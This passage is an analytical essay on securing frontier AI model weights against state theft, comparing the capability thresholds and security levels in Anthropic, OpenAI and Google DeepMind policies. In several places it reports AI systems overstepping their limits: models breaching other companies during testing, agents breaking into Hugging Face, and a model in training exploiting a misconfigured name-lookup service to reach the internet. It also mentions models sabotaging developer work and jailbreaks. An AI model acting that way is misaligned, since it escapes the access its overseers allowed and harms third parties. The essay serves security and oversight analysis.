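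Developers can restrict distillation, which can substitute for stealing a model's weights. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected imitators. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and that such measures could help widen Chinese models' lag to as much as nine months. But a company that can no longer learn enough from a model's outputs has more to gain from its weights. Government restrictions on access can have the same effect. In June 2026 the US government required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. These measures may still be worthwhile, but a developer that blocks the easier routes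 should expect more attempts to steal the weights.

A state can also steal the knowledge needed to build its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years behind on methods needs eight times as much computation as the leader to match its performance, and stealing the methods would remove that disadvantage. Stolen methods can remain useful for several generations of models, while a stolen model soon falls behind.

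A rival can also get the methods by hiring engineers who know them. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats, such as recruiting an insider, as highly feasible for all five attacker classes.

A state that is short of chips still has more use for a stolen model than for stolen methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so even a state that mainly wants methods has some reason to steal the weights.

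### The thief's need for chips

The number of chips a thief needs depends on how the stolen model will be used. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fills 14 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes some additional memory. A state with a serious intelligence service can get that many chips. Cyber operations also need little computation by a state's standards. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost roughly $85 at Anthropic's commercial prices. A shortage of chips therefore barely reduces a stolen model's value for cyber operations.

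Commercial and research uses of stolen weights need far more computing power than espionage does. A company serving millions of customers has to run many copies of a model at once, and AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as the model that plans them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models is in the United States and China. Most other states could do little commercially with stolen weights, though they might still use them for espionage.

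China has the computing power to use stolen weights more widely, but its developers are short of chips. Reuters reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. In November 2026, the US government said it would restrict China's access further. Buying computing power elsewhere may also be hard, because Epoch AI estimates that worldwide demand for running models is growing much faster than supply.

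A chip shortage limits what a thief can do with stolen weights, but it also makes a finished model more attractive to steal, because training one takes a large number of chips for months. A state with few chips would thus gain the most from using stolen weights for cyber operations or distilling them into smaller models, and the least from offering the model to customers worldwide.

### Public evidence of state interest

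Known intrusions at AI companies show that attackers can get in, but provide little evidence of their motives. The Cipher Brief's article cites the 2023 compromise of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of AI designs, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee for stealing AI trade secrets. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The OpenAI and Google cases concern technical secrets, not weights. The Microsoft case is weak evidence of interest in AI, because spies have many other reasons to read the email of a company that serves governments.

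The distillation campaigns are better evidence that Chinese companies want the abilities of American models. The role of the Chinese state is less clear. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers.

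This evidence suggests that the government would welcome the abilities of frontier models, but it doesn't show that the government would mount a top-priority operation to get them. Distillation is cheap and has so far carried little penalty, so a state or company would find it worthwhile even if it placed only modest value on the models. In terms of the inequality, K is low, so the campaigns are evidence only that V exceeds a low threshold. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert distillation. If the US imposes them and Chinese companies continue anyway, that will be stronger evidence of how much they value the models.

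The main evidence on the weights themselves is that Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public theft as of December 2025. This is reassuring only if developers are well protected against states, and they may not be. In December 2026 Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is accurate, the companies' defences are below the level meant to stop a standard state operation, so strong security is unlikely to explain why no theft has come to light.

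The lack of public reports of states stealing frontier weights is more reassuring if such thefts would usually become public. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that some state has stolen frontier weights. Hearing of no thefts lowers that estimate to about 47% if the public would learn of one theft in ten, and to about 9% if it would learn of nine in ten. These numbers are also invented, but there are good reasons to think the true chance of disclosure is low. Copying is hard to notice, developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a government that detects a theft may keep quiet to protect its sources. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026), a deputy director at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

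The absence of reported thefts also does not show that thefts are common. It changes estimates of their frequency very little in either direction, so those estimates have to rest on attackers' motives and abilities and on the state of the defences.

The performance of Chinese models offers one indirect clue about whether frontier weights have been stolen. A company with stolen weights could release a model close to the frontier, so Kimi K3's failure on the hardest exploits is some evidence that Moonshot did not have them. That failure has no bearing on whether an intelligence agency has stolen a model and kept it for its own operations, which is the use that needs the fewest chips and depends most on secrecy.

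## Which capabilities should trigger protection against states

Company policies tie security levels to capabilities because a developer can test a model's abilities more easily than it can judge an attacker's intentions. The main capabilities that might trigger stronger protection are helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, helping state weapons programmes, carrying out cyber operations, automating part of AI research, and greatly accelerating that research. Who would gain most from a stolen copy depends on the capability, and those people are often not the ones most able to steal it.

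### Help for novices with biological or chemical weapons

The lower weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is CBRN-3, which concerns help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard at this threshold because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause damage with these weapons, and because Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset that.

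Novices cannot break into a frontier developer's network, so they could get the weights only if someone else stole them and then sold, leaked or published them. Under the uplift test, the required security level therefore depends on who might do that. Criminal syndicates (OC3) could, which points to SL3. A developer could argue for SL2 if it expects syndicates to prefer to steal things that are easier to sell. Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL2 for the comparable threshold in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

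Anthropic also doubted that theft is the most likely route to this harm. In the changelog of version 2.2, it wrote that the dangerous scenarios involve large numbers of users with unguarded access to the model, and that a universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to that. This is reasonable for a widely available model, since a jailbreak can spread among thousands of users without any intrusion. However, a developer can block a jailbreak once it finds it but can't recall stolen weights.

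The interest test does not justify protection against states at this threshold. Few intelligence agencies would steal a model because it can teach science graduates to make weapons. A state might steal the model for its other abilities and then let it spread, but that risk depends on the model's general value, which a biology test does not measure.

### Help for state weapons programmes

CBRN-4 covers the ability to help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes, for instance by designing novel weapons or removing technical barriers. The leading powers would gain much less because they already employ world-class specialists. The states best able to mount a top-priority operation (OC5) therefore have the least use for this ability, so the uplift test supports SL4 more than SL5. North Korea may be an exception, because it has modest scientific resources but very capable hackers.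 For the states that do gain, the interest test gives the same result as the uplift test, since help with weapons is itself a motive for theft.

The threshold has since changed twice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and covered models that could help "threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Version 3.3 revised the threshold again in May 2026. To meet the current threshold, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model must be able to replace scarce human expertise, letting a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs do what otherwise requires recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon need only be capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19.

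The threshold no longer mentions state programmes, so a rich private group could be the main beneficiary of a model that meets it. Anthropic still recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level meant to defend against state operations. This makes sense if some states remain outside a credible safety regime and would gain from the model, but meeting the threshold is no longer enough to show that they would gain.

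Neither weapons threshold is easy to test. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models appeared before such studies finished. It applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Taking the same precaution at a threshold that requires SL4 would be far more expensive.

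### Cyber operations

Cyber ability is the simplest case for state-level protection. Intelligence agencies already employ people who could use a stolen model at once, and they need few chips to do it. The uplift test and the interest test both select states because the model makes their attacks faster and more numerous. A stolen copy could even help the thief break into the developer again and take the next model. Under either test, a model needs at least SL4 once it can do work that currently requires skilled operators. It needs SL5 if it can do what the best agencies cannot, because a leading state would then have reason to give the theft top priority.

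In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate, which it described as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples included finding chains of previously unknown flaws and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic said the exact threshold and the right safeguards were unclear, and that a stronger standard might be unnecessary if defenders could use similar abilities. It planned to consult experts, test models and publish updates about every six months.

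The point about defenders has some merit when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. A model that finds flaws also helps software companies repair them, and the developer can give those companies access first. The point is much weaker when the developer is deciding how well to guard the weights, because a thief who takes the model before release gets it no later than the defenders do, which removes their head start. Anthropic could have set a security trigger while leaving the release question open.

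Cyber ability is also harder to divide into levels than weapons ability. A novice either can or cannot make a working pathogen, at least in principle, but hackers of every skill level already succeed against some targets. Each new model improves their results a little, so any fixed threshold will look arbitrary.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, defines two cyber capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind has had cyber thresholds since 2024, but the September 2025 version of its framework pairs its cyber threshold with only roughly SL2, which does not protect against the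 states that would gain most from stealing such a model.

Closed models' cyber ability became a practical problem for developers after it jumped in April 2026. Later that year, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described models that had breached other companies during testing. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Anthropic did not change its formal thresholds to match. Version 3.4 of those thresholds, effective July 2026, covers two kinds of weapons help, misaligned AI systems, and automated research, but has none for cyber operations.

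Omitting a cyber threshold may matter less than it appears to, because models that are very good at attacking software tend to be good at writing it, and software skill is a large part of AI research. The automated-research threshold could therefore trigger stronger security at about the same time as a cyber threshold would. But a model specialised in finding software flaws could be valuable to hostile intelligence agencies while doing little for research, so it might not reach the automated-research threshold.

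A cyber trigger would work best if it depended on how a model compares with those attackers can already download. If the best open-weight models trail by six or seven months on cyber tasks, the added danger from stealing a closed model lasts for roughly that long. A developer could require SL4 for any model that is clearly better than the open ones at building working exploits, and relax the requirement for that model once the open ones catch up. In practice, a developer at the frontier would always have a newer model that needed the protection.

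### Partial automation of AI research

At AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, version 2.2 required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic also set an earlier checkpoint, when a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By then it aimed to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard or be close to it.

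Anthropic's main concern at AI R&D-4 was that AI systems could sabotage the company's work from inside, which security against outside theft does little to prevent. It wrote that the threat models for this threshold "generally do not depend on model weight theft," so it did not ask for more security.

A rival developer with enough chips could still benefit from a stolen model by running thousands of copies as junior staff. Whether this counts as uplift depends on how broadly the model's original developer defines harm. If harm means weapons, the state gains nothing yet, and ASL-3 is defensible. If harm includes a hostile state reaching dangerous AI sooner, the state gains directly, and the uplift test points to SL4. The interest test also points to SL4, because any company or state trying to catch up would value saving research labour.

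### Large acceleration of AI research

An AI reaches the AI R&D-5 threshold if it fits two years of average growth in effective compute into one. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2 for training computation, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training, such as better prompting. The last factor is an informal estimate. If it were 2, two years of growth would be about 550-fold instead of the roughly 1,000-fold that Anthropic used. Anthropic expected that this threshold might need a standard above ASL-4.

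Version 3.4 replaced this with a threshold that a developer reaches if its models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A developer also reaches it if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly comes in large part from automated research and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The doubling is measured against both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

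The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast, which is useful because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this on 10 November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold based on its expected future models. However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

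Nearly every capable attacker gains from a model of this kind. It would help a state develop better AI for weapons, surveillance and hacking, so both tests support at least SL4. They support SL5 once a leading state would give top priority to stealing the model.

### How the policies compare

The table lists the main capability triggers and the security attached to each. For version 3.4, it shows what Anthropic recommends to the industry, which in some rows differs from what the company plans to do itself.

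| Capability | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help for novices | CBRN-3: ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Help to actors with low or medium resources: about SL2 | High: "High" security controls |
| Help with advanced or novel weapons | CBRN-4: ASL-4 expected | About SL4 | No separate threshold | Critical: halt development until a security standard exists |
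| Cyber operations | Under assessment, no threshold | No threshold | Help with high-impact attacks: about SL2 | High: "High" controls; Critical: halt as above |
| Partial automation of AI research | AI R&D-4: ASL-3 | No security threshold | Progress about twice the historical rate: about SL3 | High, like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer: "High" controls |
| Large acceleration of AI research | AI R&D-5: at least ASL-4 | Doubled progress or full replacement of research staff: about SL4 | Full automation of any AI research team: about SL4 | Critical, such as a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time: halt as above |

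The companies disagree most about how to protect a model that doubles the rate of progress. Google DeepMind recommends protection against criminals and insiders, whereas Anthropic recommends protection against states. Google DeepMind reserves SL4 for models that can replace a whole research team. Protection against only criminals and insiders is hard to justify for a model that doubles progress, because the states and rival companies that want it most would go beyond the methods of a criminal syndicate.

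OpenAI does not use RAND's levels. Its rule for Critical models stops development, which makes it look the strictest, but the rule does not specify which attackers a sufficient standard would have to withstand. A developer could therefore comply by writing a standard it already meets.

Anthropic asks less of the industry than of itself at the novice threshold. It plans to maintain ASL-3 protections, but its recommendation mentions only opportunistic theft, which ASL-2 security was meant to stop in version 2.2. A developer following the recommendation would still have to argue that theft would not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The suggested precautions might not support that argument if a determined syndicate tried to steal the weights.

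### Company plans and industry recommendations since version 3.0

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to specify the required safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached a threshold. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not ready, Anthropic would pause the training. The thresholds above ASL-3 would eventually have required defence against states before training could continue.

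Version 3.0 removed that condition for Anthropic acting alone. For each threshold, the policy now lists the company's own plans, which it expects to achieve regardless of what competitors do, alongside its more ambitious recommendations for the industry.

For both weapons thresholds, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and to extend them to more uses of the model at the higher threshold. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage. GovAI summarises the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets. Anthropic says it will grade itself against these goals but does not consider them hard commitments. It says it had launched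 the moonshot projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met a separate goal, on finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, almost three months early.

SL4 appears only in the recommendations to the industry, which also call for controls on employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, its own plan therefore called for more security research and closer monitoring but set no date by which its weights had to be safe from states.

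Anthropic's main reason for the split was that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In the announcement, it also said that ambiguous test results had made a weak case for joint action, that the US government had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

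These reasons justify different amounts of retreat. The difficulty of SL5 does not explain why there is no firm plan to reach SL4, the level that Anthropic recommends. The competitive argument is also weaker for weight security than for other safeguards, such as refusing to release a model, which sends customers to rivals. Weight security that slows research does put a company at a competitive disadvantage, but it also protects the company's own investment.

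Anthropic rejected the easier solution of defining ASL-4 loosely enough to comply with it. A strict commitment that a company expects to break does little good, but a weak one with an impressive name may be worse. By publishing the recommendations beside its plans, Anthropic at least lets readers see how the two differ.

An appendix to version 3.0 makes some measures depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival that has or will soon have such a model can already make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. If any single rival has a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it at similar cost, but won't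 necessarily delay development to do so. The first two commitments could bind Anthropic to something like SL4, but both require knowledge of rivals' unreleased models that a company will seldom have.

Its competitors also publish demanding triggers for their most dangerous models while reserving the right to act differently if other developers do. Google DeepMind presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

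A company can do more than its policy requires, and version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause. Scripps News reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, partly to set up computing systems that would better protect the weights. Such a decision helps, but rivals and regulators cannot plan around it as they could around a fixed trigger.

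### Greenblatt's case for earlier triggers

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed that research ability should trigger state-level protection sooner. He would require ASL-4 security at AI R&D-4, where version 2.2 required ASL-3, and SL5 once AI research speeds up around tenfold.

The case for protecting a model at AI R&D-4 against states starts with its value to a thief. Even if the developer worries most about sabotage by its own model, the ability that makes sabotage possible also makes a copy valuable. A state that runs the copy gains a research workforce, and the theft shortens the leader's lead. This matters for safety because a developer that finds a problem is under more pressure to continue, rather than slow down, when a rival has the same model.

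Timing is another reason to require ASL-4 at AI R&D-4. If automated research speeds up progress, a developer may pass quickly from AI R&D-4 to AI R&D-5. Requiring ASL-4 only at AI R&D-5 would leave the least time to build it just when the model is improving fastest. Requiring it at AI R&D-4 would slow development somewhat early on but protect the model during that period.

How early the SL5 trigger comes depends on what the tenfold speed-up measures. Ten times as much research labour does not produce ten times the progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A simple model makes the rate of progress proportional to labour raised to a power a, with computing power held fixed:

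speed-up in progress = (speed-up in labour)^a

For illustration, a tenfold increase in labour makes progress about 3.2 times as fast if a = 0.5, and about twice as fast, which is Anthropic's threshold, if a = 0.3. If Greenblatt's tenfold figure means labour, he would require SL5 near the point where Anthropic recommends SL4. If it means progress itself, his trigger comes later than every threshold in the companies' policies, including OpenAI's fivefold one, though the policies are not stricter about the security level.

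A state that is short of chips could still benefit from a stolen AI workforce. It can assign the chips it has to its best research group, and the model may be most valuable for helping that group use them more efficiently.

Another objection is that strict security slows the leader's research and so shrinks the lead it is meant to protect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer leads by six months and that a theft would wipe out the lead. With a 30% chance of theft, the expected lead is 4.2 months. If SL4 cuts the chance to 10% but delays research by two months, the expected lead falls to 3.6 months. If the delay is only one month, the expected lead rises to 4.5 months. The break-even delay is about 1.3 months, but it would be more than three months if the chance of theft without SL4 were 60%. Whether SL4 preserves more of the lead therefore depends on how likely theft is and how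 much the security measures slow research. Critics and supporters of early SL4 often give only one of these figures.

The threshold is also vague. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Forecasts are not much more reliable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, forecasts that are too low are a reason to set the trigger earlier, because a developer that relies on them will start building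 protection too late.

The most serious problem is that if no developer can reach SL5, a rule requiring it at a given speed-up would in effect prohibit training beyond that point. Greenblatt's supporters can accept this and argue that a developer unable to protect such a model from a leading state should not create it. But if only one company obeyed the rule, it would stop while others continued, the situation that led Anthropic to separate its plans from its recommendations. The SL5 trigger therefore needs a government either to enforce it on every developer or to help build the protection in time.

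Requiring SL4 at AI R&D-4 is the stronger half of the proposal. States are among the attackers who would want such a model, a well-funded developer that starts early can reach SL4, and the developer keeps part of the benefit. The main uncertainty is how much SL4 would slow the developer's research.

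## Why protection must be in place before training

The security a model's weights require should be working by the time training produces the abilities that call for it, because a powerful model can endanger the public before release if someone steals it or misuses it inside the company. METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before release and then adding whatever protection the results call for suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. It compares powerful models instead to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories have to secure long before anyone puts the research to use.

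### The premises and how they fit together

The argument has five premises:

1. An attacker can copy a checkpoint as soon as the developer saves it.
2. Nobody can undo the theft.
3. Tests confirm a dangerous ability only after training has produced it.
4. An intruder or compromised component already inside the developer's systems stays there while the model improves.
5. A developer cannot add strong protection at once.

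The argument for protecting weights before training depends on three premises. The first is that attackers can copy checkpoints during training. If they could not, protection could wait until training ended. The second is that theft is irreversible. If a developer could recall a stolen copy, it could repair its mistakes. The third is that either tests or protection are slow, because a developer with instant versions of both could raise its security the moment a checkpoint became dangerous. The argument does not require hidden intruders, which a given developer may not have, but they strengthen it because even an instant upgrade may come too late if they are already present.

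### How dangerous an early checkpoint is

Checkpoints are exposed. In May 2025 Thiergart said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, although she expected them to scale this back. RAND points out that the large size of frontier weights makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. This helps most where data leaves the building. Inside a training cluster, the chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that this traffic makes it less useful to divide the network into sections and inspect what passes between them.

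Early in training, a model can do very little, and nobody would mount an expensive operation to steal a checkpoint. If a developer trains a new model with four times the effective compute of its last one, the new model very roughly matches the old one a quarter of the way through the run. In a 12-week run, the first three weeks produce nothing more capable than the developer already had, and the other nine produce checkpoints more capable than any model the developer has tested. The crossover usually comes somewhat later, because a model in mid-run tends to perform worse than a finished model trained with the same computation. Much of the ability that matters for cyber operations and research also comes from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

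But a thief can do some of this later training. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic included a safety margin in its tests in case someone stole a model in the following months and improved it until it crossed a capability threshold. The margin covered only techniques available to a moderately resourced group. A state with its own chips and AI companies could improve the model further, so a half-trained model is more dangerous in the hands of such a state than in those of a criminal group.

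Protection therefore has to work before the first checkpoint that a plausible thief could turn into a dangerous model, which may be weeks after training starts. The developer will usually need it from the start, because the security design determines how the training run works. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires all systems with direct access to the weights, including those used for training, to be in isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media, which, according to the standard, may make it infeasible to spread one training run across several sites. A developer that had already started such a run would have to redesign it to comply.

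### Late tests and hidden intruders

OpenAI's Astra model is a recent example of tests lagging behind training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began tightening security during Astra's development, including by encrypting its weights. After preliminary tests in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, and it paused all work on the model that did not meet the stricter requirements. Some of that work had evidently been running under weaker controls, even though the model may already have had critical cyber capabilities.

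A developer can shorten this delay by testing checkpoints. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for this when forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. Under the framework, staff should also start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Testing a checkpoint still takes time, and training may continue meanwhile, so some delay remains unless the developer stops training during every round of tests.

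The premise about intruders is harder to check, because nobody outside the companies knows whether attackers are already inside. An intruder would be most worrying in a data centre's management layer, the controllers and software that install low-level code on the machines and assign work to them. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster. An intruder there could wait through months of training and copy only the final weights.

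A thorough upgrade will remove many intruders, since it replaces passwords, keys and sometimes machines. Criminals are unlikely to keep their access through it, but an intelligence agency that has tampered with hardware or low-level code might. In the earlier example, a $400 million upgrade lowers the chance of theft from 20% to 8% and avoids $600 million of expected harm. If there is a 5% chance that an intruder is already inside, survives the upgrade and takes the weights, the chance of theft after the upgrade is 12.6%, and the upgrade avoids only $370 million of expected harm, which is less than it costs. Upgrading before the intruder arrived could have avoided the full $600 million.

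Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard requires the company to secure the software and hardware supply chain it uses to develop models, so that compromised components do not get in and only trusted code and hardware run. A developer that introduces these controls partway through a project has to re-examine everything it has already installed.

### What section 6.2 allowed a developer to do late

The best objection is that a developer can react quickly without a full upgrade. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out, in section 6.2, how Anthropic would do this if a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not implement immediately.

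Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance as the ASL-3 standard but were faster or simpler to introduce. For example, it could store the weights in a single-purpose, isolated network that met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, had to approve such measures and share their plan with the board. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would delete the weights. It expected the interim options to make deletion rare.

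Isolation works because stored weights are much easier to protect than weights in use. A developer can encrypt a copy, keep it on disconnected drives and split the key among several people. Even a state would find that copy hard to reach. But a model in use has to be unencrypted in the memory of many chips, and software has to pass requests to it and return its answers.

The table compares these responses using invented numbers. In this example, a model becomes dangerous during training, tests confirm this a month later, and a full security upgrade takes another 12 months. The chance of theft is 1% a month under the old protection and 0.2% a month under the new. The risk of theft from an isolated copy is negligible.

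| Developer's choice | Chance of theft over 13 months | Can it use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Old protection until the upgrade is ready | 12.2% | Yes |
| Full protection before training | 2.6% | Yes |
| Isolate the weights within a week of the test result | 1.2% | No, until the upgrade is ready |
| Delete the weights on the day of the test result | 1.0% | No |

Isolation and deletion carry a lower risk of theft than early protection, because the model is either locked away for the year or no longer exists. A developer willing to train a model and then set it aside therefore does not need strong protection in advance, except for the month before the tests. The argument for early protection is much stronger for a developer that intends to use the model, as does nearly every company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

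Commercial pressure also makes the promise of deletion hard to believe. The company would have to destroy the model when it was most valuable, perhaps while rivals were close behind. It would keep its methods and could train the model again once it had better security, but it would lose several months and the money it spent on computing. The company would also have to find every checkpoint and backup, including any on a researcher's laptop, and deleting them would not affect a copy that had already been stolen.

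In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, proposes that the US government build small pilot facilities that can run a model but not pretrain one. Among other uses, they would be "emergency" facilities for models that turn out after training to need the highest protection. A developer could then keep using a dangerous model without having built a secure training cluster. But someone has to build the facility before it is needed, and a developer that could not pretrain securely would face the same problem with its next model.

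Section 6.2 also required Anthropic to monitor each new model during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. If the new model reached at least the same effective compute as the model that had been found to require ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause its training until the company had put the ASL-3 Security Standard in place and established that it was sufficient.

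This rule protected only the models that came after the first dangerous one, because the first model to cross a threshold had no predecessor that required ASL-3. Anthropic introduced the policy as a commitment not to train models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but section 6.2 allowed the company to train the first such model with weaker security, discover its abilities afterwards and then isolate or delete it. The main precaution against this was a footnote that let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training when a model tested just below a threshold.

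OpenAI's Astra case shows how disruptive a pause in training can be. Following the August finding and a July incident in which its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the higher standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to upgraded systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes to get there".

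OpenAI moved some work to stricter systems within weeks, which is partly evidence against the claim that protection cannot be added late. Bengio and colleagues also think that companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort. But most of the measures OpenAI described were meant to limit what its own models could reach. They also make theft harder, because it is difficult to send terabytes of data out of a cluster that is cut off from the internet. Protection against a targeted state operation also has to cover staff, buildings and hardware, which take much longer to change.

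### Why safeguards on users can wait

Footnote 13 of version 2.2 made an exception to the pause. Anthropic considered meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard sufficient to continue training, even if it had not met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which covers misuse by people with access to the model.

The two standards protect against different people. Filters, monitoring and account closures restrict people who send requests through the developer's service, and nobody outside the company does that with a new model during training. Someone can steal the weights without an account, so weight security matters as soon as the weights are worth stealing.

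METR notes that withdrawing a model from the public ends the risk of misuse by customers, and ending internal use does the same for employees. After training stops, however, the weights remain a target for theft as long as the developer keeps them. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI now has a system that can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough to interrupt most misuse, but it doesn't remove any copies of the weights.

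At its High threshold, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. At the Critical threshold, it requires both during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

Footnote 13 is less convincing when a model can do harm during training. Anthropic's Deployment Standards covered employees as well as customers, so the exception let training continue without the safeguards meant to stop an employee from misusing a dangerous model. A model may also do things nobody asked for. IT之家 reports that in September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured name-lookup service to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

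According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, because it cannot yet be confident how the model will behave. Weight security is therefore necessary for training to continue, but it is no longer sufficient for models that use tools. Safeguards on customer use can still wait until the model is released.

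### Whether the risk peaks after release

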